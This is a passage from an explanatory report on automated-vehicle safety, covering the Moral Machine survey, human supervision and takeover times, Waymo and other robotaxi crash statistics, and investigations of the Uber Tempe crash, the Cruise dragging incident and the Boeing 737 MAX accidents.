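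Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, but had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one that included Latin America. Germany's ethics commission had prohibited distinctions by age, which conflicts with what most visitors wanted.

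Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors chose to take part and do not represent their countries. They also acknowledge that the dilemmas, which assume certainty about who everyone is and who will die, are technologically unrealistic. This gives engineers a good reason to set the results aside. To act on a preference for the young, a car would have to detect that its brakes have failed, estimate everyone's age, rule out every other manoeuvre and predict who would survive each impact. The classifier in an earlier example could not even reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a road sign.

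*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* goes further and argues that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes how a car instead makes a sequence of decisions while the situation is still uncertain. For example, a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h may estimate a small chance that someone will step out. If it slows to 40 km/h, its braking distance at 8 metres per second squared falls from about 12 metres to 8. This helps a pedestrian of any age, and the engineer has to decide how high that chance must be before the car slows down. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* looks for ways to test whether a car behaves sensibly in unfamiliar situations, which examiners take for granted in a human learner.

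Awad and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a car distributes risk among the people around it even when no one has to die. Menon and Alexander's car, which keeps closer to a small car than to a lorry, is an everyday example. But participants in the Moral Machine judged only cases in which someone was certain to die, so we can infer little from their answers about how people want a car to distribute small risks.

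### Bainbridge's ironies

Many systems keep a human supervisor to catch the machine's errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described why this is difficult, drawing mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave an operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The operator must then handle the situations that the designers did not know how to automate.

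Operators need practice to control a process by hand, and automation takes that practice away. They also need a current picture of the process to diagnose a fault, and someone who has only been watching takes time to build one. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion from earlier vigilance studies that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Her paper adds that if a computer uses more information to make a better decision than people can, the operator cannot check it in real time.

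In an invented example, a car's automation makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres. The driver sees errors often and catches 99 per cent of them, so the car crashes once per 100,000 kilometres. The manufacturer then improves the automation until it makes only one error per 100,000 kilometres. A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year now sees an error about once in seven years, stops expecting any, and catches half of them. The car now crashes once per 200,000 kilometres, so a hundredfold reduction in errors has only halved the crash rate.

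### Takeover times

Level 3 cars allow the driver to look away until the system asks for help. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants to study takeover time. They defined this as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The 520 reported values averaged 2.72 seconds.

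Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over than those with free hands, in experiments that compared the two directly. They took over 1.41 seconds sooner with an audible warning than with a purely visual one, although few studies tested this. People were a second faster the second time they took over, so results from practised participants probably underestimate how long ordinary drivers would take, since they may go months without a request. Drivers took longer when they had more time available. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown and reflects how long people chose to take rather than how long they needed.

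Averages conceal the slow drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and note that takeover times usually have a long tail. They cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, one driver in twenty needs about 7.8 seconds or more. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres every second:

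| | Takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all reported values | 2.7 s | 91 m |
| Average when holding a device | 3.6 s | 120 m |
| Older drivers who had been reading, average | 4.3 s | 144 m |
| Slowest 1 in 20 of these | 7.8 s | 260 m |
| Slowest 1 in 100 of these | 10.3 s | 343 m |

Stopping from this speed at 5 metres per second squared takes another 111 metres. A system that allows for the slowest driver in a hundred must therefore detect the problem about 450 metres ahead, unless it starts braking by itself. But if every driver gets a very long warning, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its particular driver will need and add a margin, though they say this needs further investigation.

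Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can move the wheel or pedal within two seconds without regaining control, for example by swerving into the next lane.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that a mistake cannot hurt them, and most expect something to happen within the hour. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably mostly trained testers who were watching the road, so their average is not evidence that simulator studies overestimate how long ordinary drivers take.

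### Errors without a warning

In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the system asked the driver to take over. A failure to detect a pedestrian triggers no such request, so the driver has to notice the error unprompted. This requires the sustained attention that Bainbridge doubted people could provide.

In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes while following another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object, although they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

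These drivers apparently saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Cameras that monitor a driver's gaze would not have detected the problem. The estimate has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 19 to 39 per cent, and people may behave less cautiously on a test track, where they assume that the organisers have made everything safe. On the other hand, half an hour is short compared with months of commuting with the same system.

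### Remote assistance

Driverless cars have no supervisor on board, but companies keep people in control centres. In remote driving, an operator steers the car over a video link, and any delay in the link adds to the operator's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds means the car travels another 4 metres before it responds. In remote assistance, the car keeps control of its steering and brakes, and a person answers questions such as whether it may drive around a parked lorry. The car can wait for the answer, so a delay is usually just an inconvenience, but it is more serious if the car is blocking an ambulance. The answer can still be wrong, and the person sees only what the car's cameras show.

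Remote assistance returns a few delegated decisions to a human, so its safety depends partly on how many cars each person serves. The driverless taxi company Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that a car was receiving help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. If one assistant serves 20 cars that each need help 3 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two or more cars will need help at once about 12 per cent of the time. If ten assistants share 200 such cars, requests will outnumber assistants only about 4 per cent of the time.

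Pooling remote staff across cars helps much less if all the cars need help for the same reason, and a staffing ratio based on ordinary days does not cover that case. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person for confirmation. The company later reported that the surge of requests caused a backlog, and that some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

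### When supervision reduces risk

Trained supervisors prevent some collisions. Waymo's public road data from 2020 cover more than six million miles, mostly with a test driver aboard, and include 47 collisions and other contacts. In 29 of them, the test driver intervened and the contact occurred only in Waymo's later simulation. Individual simulations may be wrong, but it is hard to believe that all 29 interventions were unnecessary. Unlike commuters, these drivers were trained to supervise the car, and watching it was their job. Even so, training did not prevent the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe.

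The time a human supervisor has to respond probably matters more than training. A physician reviewing a prescription can think about it for ten minutes, look up a laboratory result and phone the patient, whereas a driver at 120 km/h has a few seconds. Supervision also works better if the system can detect when it needs help and keep everyone safe until help arrives. Automatic emergency braking avoids the problem of human vigilance by reversing the roles, so that the human drives and the machine monitors continuously.

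A developer who relies on a supervisor in a safety case can treat the supervisor as another component with an error rate. If the automation makes a dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres and the limit is one crash per 10 million kilometres, the supervisor must catch 99.9 per cent of the errors. Victor's drivers avoided the obstacle 72 per cent of the time, and at that rate there would be a crash every 36,000 kilometres. To demonstrate 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need to stage about 3,000 errors that the supervisors were not expecting, and the supervisors would have to catch all of them.

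## Crash records of driverless cars in service

Driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic with no supervisor aboard. Researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities, but the comparison is difficult because companies and human drivers report different crashes, and because the taxis and human-driven cars use different streets and carry different numbers of people.

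### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, mentions, for example, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Waymo cites an official estimate that they still fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes.

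The choice of threshold can reverse the result. From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in driverless operation, meaning with no human driver in the vehicle, whether or not it carried passengers. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' counts give these comparisons:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
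|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Waymo warns against comparing the rate of crashed vehicles with the rate of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

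Damage and towing are poor measures of crash severity for automated cars. These cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all American operators, reports 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 after which the other vehicle did.

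Waymo's cars also drove on a different mix of roads from human drivers. They did not use freeways in driverless operation before 2025, while 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures. They could not match the remaining streets as closely, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

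A human-driven car also always has someone in it who can get hurt, whereas about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19 per cent involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent of those with occupied cars. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 74 per cent below the human rate instead of 81 per cent. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Severity here means how bad a crash is once it has happened, so the estimate does not affect the difference in the number of crashes.

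Sending cars out empty exposes fewer people to injury, but it also adds traffic. With an injury-crash rate 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Waymo's published data

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on surface streets in these areas, regardless of who was at fault:

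| Outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can hardly explain the difference, even with so few crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

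The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars compare less well with human drivers. Empty vehicles affect the airbag figure less, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

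Waymo's cars avoided some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit automated cars from behind about eight times as often as automated cars hit the vehicle in front.

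Waymo chose the methods and stands to gain from a favorable result, but it publishes the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The calculation cannot adjust for time of day, which is a weakness because human drivers crash more often late at night.

### The Insurance Institute study

Teoh and colleagues used the same federal reports but a different method. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records from all operators to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736 incidents.

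Three researchers read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. The researchers judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and included both groups in the results. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

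A later report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, shows how hard such judgements can be. In October 2026, a pickup truck drove the wrong way up a one-way street in Atlanta, and its trailer touched a stationary Waymo as it turned. The passenger went to hospital with "alleged minor injuries". The report mentions damage to the car but omits its extent and the street names.

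The 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, or 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, and one crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48 per cent below the human rate.

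The overall result would hold even if the coding contained quite large errors. The federal data record police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes that the researchers judged unreportable. If the same share of the company's driverless crashes judged unreportable should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44 per cent below the human rate.

The study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but it depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote. Jang found evidence that such descriptions can mislead. A language model that classified crashes from the text recognised only 7 of the 26 in which the damaged areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same descriptions. Misleading descriptions could affect Teoh and colleagues' finding that the automated car was rarely the main contributor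 more than they affect the total number of crashes.

### San Francisco and cyclists

The two analyses found similar reductions in injuries overall, 82 and 81 per cent, although they count different crashes. Waymo includes any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out those that would probably never have been reported to the police. The rates for human drivers in the two analyses differ in roughly the same proportion as the rates for driverless cars.

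Waymo's analysis and the Insurance Institute study by Teoh and colleagues seem to disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while the Institute study reports 35 per cent fewer crashes. Part of the difference arises because only Waymo's figure is limited to injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, the Institute study's figures imply a reduction of 76 per cent. Most of the remaining difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the Institute study.

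Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's benchmark only to about 4.6. Geography probably accounts for more of the difference between the benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Dense streets are more dangerous for any driver, so Waymo's comparison is arguably fairer, but it relies on a more complicated model. The official figure for human mileage in San Francisco also rose by 28 per cent in 2024, possibly because of an error, and this rise lowered the human crash rate in the Insurance Institute study.

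The two sources appear to conflict on cyclist crashes. Teoh and colleagues found three where human drivers would have had about 2.5, a ratio of 1.19. Waymo reports nine cyclist crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 65, a reduction of 86 per cent. The figures again measure different outcomes, because Teoh and colleagues included crashes without an injury. Waymo's figure also covers another 18 months and more than five times the distance.

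The difference in human benchmarks probably matters more than the extra distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) had already found a statistically significant reduction in cyclist injury crashes at 56.7 million miles, only slightly more than the 50 million in the Insurance Institute study. Waymo's figures imply a human benchmark of 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the Insurance Institute's benchmark for all police-reported cyclist crashes. Cyclists, like taxis, are presumably more common in city centres. The confidence interval around 1.19 runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so those three crashes are compatible with either a large improvement or a serious problem.

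### Why zero deaths proved little

No driverless Waymo was in a fatal crash in the 50 million miles covered by the Insurance Institute study. In the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal involvements, and the chance of having none would be e^(−1.1), or one in three. Even a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have none about one time in nine.

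By June 2026, the expected number had risen to about 6.0, assuming the same human rate applies to the later miles and to Atlanta. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, none apparently Waymo's fault. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, and in another a motorcyclist hit a Waymo in Arizona. This calculation excludes the third, which happened in August 2026, after the period covered by the mileage data, and in Dallas, which Waymo's figures do not cover. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car had thrown the victim of that crash into the Waymo's path.

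That leaves two known fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate runs from about 0.04 to 1.2, so the fleet's rate could still be slightly higher. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage insufficient.

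Leaving out both crashes because the Waymo was apparently blameless would hardly change the conclusion. The human figure includes blameless drivers, who would have to be left out too. If half of the human involvements were blameless, Waymo would have zero crashes against an expected three, and a fleet with the human rate would have zero about 5 per cent of the time.

The much stronger result for serious injuries does not settle whether deaths have fallen. By Waymo's definition, its three crashes with serious injury or death should include both of these fatal ones, so deaths may have fallen by less than serious injuries, but the numbers are too small to tell. The count may also change, because *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports life-threatening injuries in a November crash involving two Waymos. That crash will enter the comparison only when Waymo publishes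 the mileage for those months.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can include crashes too minor for a police report. Liability claims also give some indication of who was responsible, since people usually claim against whoever they think caused the damage. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. According to Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers over the same distance. The human figures are based on more than 500,000 claims.

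These are reductions of 88 and 92 per cent. Because newer cars have better safety equipment, Waymo (2024) also compares Waymo with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, and still reports reductions of 86 and 90 per cent. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from driving modern vehicles.

Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction could be from about 72 to 99 per cent. Both claims were still open, so Waymo's liability was not yet certain. Claims data may also exclude crashes for which Waymo was responsible but nobody claimed against it, for example when a driver accepts the blame for hitting a Waymo that braked without good reason.

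### Other operators

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. American companies must report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 18 reported crashes in California in 2026 by early October. That is 18 crashes per million miles if its cars drove one million miles, but 3.6 if they drove five million.

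AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports Tesla's claim of no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. By the formula for failure-free distances, this would rule out a rate above about one injury crash per million miles, compared with a human rate of 1.49 in the Insurance Institute study. However, the human rate includes driving on faster streets than Tesla's driverless cars mostly use. In Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports, the median speed before impact was 1 mph, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives the highest as 29 mph. Tesla's mileage also excludes driving with a safety monitor aboard.

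One operator's crash record is poor evidence about another's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Teoh and colleagues compared crash rates in early driverless operation in San Francisco, counting even minor contacts. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its commercial one. Each service had driven a million miles or less, and the companies may not have driven on the same streets at the same hours. But minor scrapes do not explain the difference, because the researchers judged 35 per cent of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's.

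None of these comparisons includes Baidu's driverless taxis, because Baidu runs them in China, where the American reporting order does not apply. Driverless lorries need a separate comparison because they are heavier, take longer to stop, and do much of their driving on freeways, which both Waymo's analysis and the Insurance Institute's leave out.

### The next release and the next city

Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have "does not mean" that a driverless service is safe. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A stricter benchmark would include only sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also says that its crash data do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that in its safety case, which it completes before releasing a new version.

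Crash data can show whether earlier safety predictions were right and, if they were, give a reason to trust the same process next time. The data are weaker evidence about any particular new version, because Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The fleet has since added about 15 million miles a month in those areas.

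If one release drives all of those miles for a month and is as dangerous as human drivers, it will probably cause about three crashes with serious injuries, and Waymo should soon notice. A release that only triples Waymo's own rate of such crashes has about a 60 per cent chance of a month without one. Injury crashes of any severity happen about ten times a month, but even with no change in the software, about one month in twelve would have 15 or more by chance. Waymo can therefore detect an update that makes its cars far more dangerous fairly quickly, but it may not notice a moderate deterioration for months.

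To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars in a new city crash less often than Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, an operator would need about 0.8 million miles without any injury crash, or 14 million without a serious-injury crash. It would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same against the Insurance Institute's rate for human drivers. An operator can gather the evidence on ordinary injuries with a small fleet before expanding, but for deaths it has to rely largely on its record elsewhere.

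Waymo's safety record has so far carried over well between similar cities. Two crashes in its first half-million miles in Austin made its record there look slightly worse than that of human drivers. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. It reports 87 per cent fewer in Atlanta.

Insurers often combine old and new experience through credibility weighting, in which local results count for more as they accumulate. Suppose the rate in other cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a new city has two in its first million. If the insurer gives the local result a weight of one third, it estimates a rate of about 1.1 per million miles for the new city. The right weight depends on how similar the cities are, which is hard to judge when the new city has conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as appreciable snow,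 which is absent from all five of Waymo's areas.

Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where higher speeds make the same mistake more dangerous. Waymo later began running driverless cars on freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California has since banned the cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and that Waymo has suspended freeway driving everywhere. The 271 million miles provided little evidence that this would happen because they were all on surface streets.

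## Accident investigations: where the assurance failed

Waymo's crash record gave little warning of the trouble on freeways, and it cannot show why any particular car failed. Accident investigators start from a single failure and work backwards through recorded data, company documents and interviews. They try to establish what the machine decided and which of its developers' beliefs were false.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

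On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, gives this sequence:

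| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Moving along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
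| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. So it kept predicting that she would stay still or cycle along the next lane, although her successive positions showed her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

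The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, which they called action suppression, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its software allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

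The pause probably mattered less than it seems. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph without the pause, instead of 39. The larger failure came in the four seconds before the pause, when the car had plenty of time to brake gently.

Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for such limitations, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her more slowly.

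Uber had made this lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

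The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone partly fits this ranking. The driver did neglect her job, but the experiments on supervision suggest that people do that job badly.

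Uber removed the pause and changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and created a safety department. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

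*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from engineers. The taxi's collision detection misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software then followed its usual plan of moving out of traffic to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but does not necessarily minimize it. In this case, the safest action was to keep the car where it was.

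Several measurements contradicted the assessment of a side impact. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and one front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The wheel slip eventually triggered a fault mode that stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The engineers found that nothing had broken in the hardware or software, so this was a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 covers. They conceded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

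Cruise had remote assistants, but the car was not designed to wait for them. They connected within five seconds, while the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars blocking traffic had encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He recommends that cars wait briefly for human help after any collision, even if this holds up traffic.

He also questions whether the first impact was unavoidable. The car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The car tracked her until the other driver hit her, then lost her. When she entered its lane again, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would have avoided contact.

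The company then told regulators too little. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud because they intended to let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise gave the media a shorter video that stopped before its car hit the pedestrian.

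Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Koopman notes that a senior company lawyer and the communications director approved a draft of the first report that omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company recalled 950 cars and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned. Fortune (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's criticism of a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

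Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors. Cruise emphasised the report's finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the meetings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business a month later.

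A regulator that relies on companies to report their own accidents needs complete reports. With the dragging left out, the Cruise crash looked like one that a human driver had caused and the autonomous car had handled reasonably well, and nobody would have known to change what the cars did after a collision.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a flight-control function that used ordinary written rules and had no learned component.

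The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up further at steep angles. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, so this was a delegated decision, although a narrow one. It relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that sensor gave a reading that was far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally. Five seconds after the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again.

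In its hazard assessments, Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the tests of this assumption were too easy because Boeing's simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this. A faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews had to find the cause among these signals, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

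Boeing's assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the NTSB notes, so the regulator shared the error. Evidence against these assumptions existed before the accidents. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, whereas the official guidance assumed a response time of four seconds.

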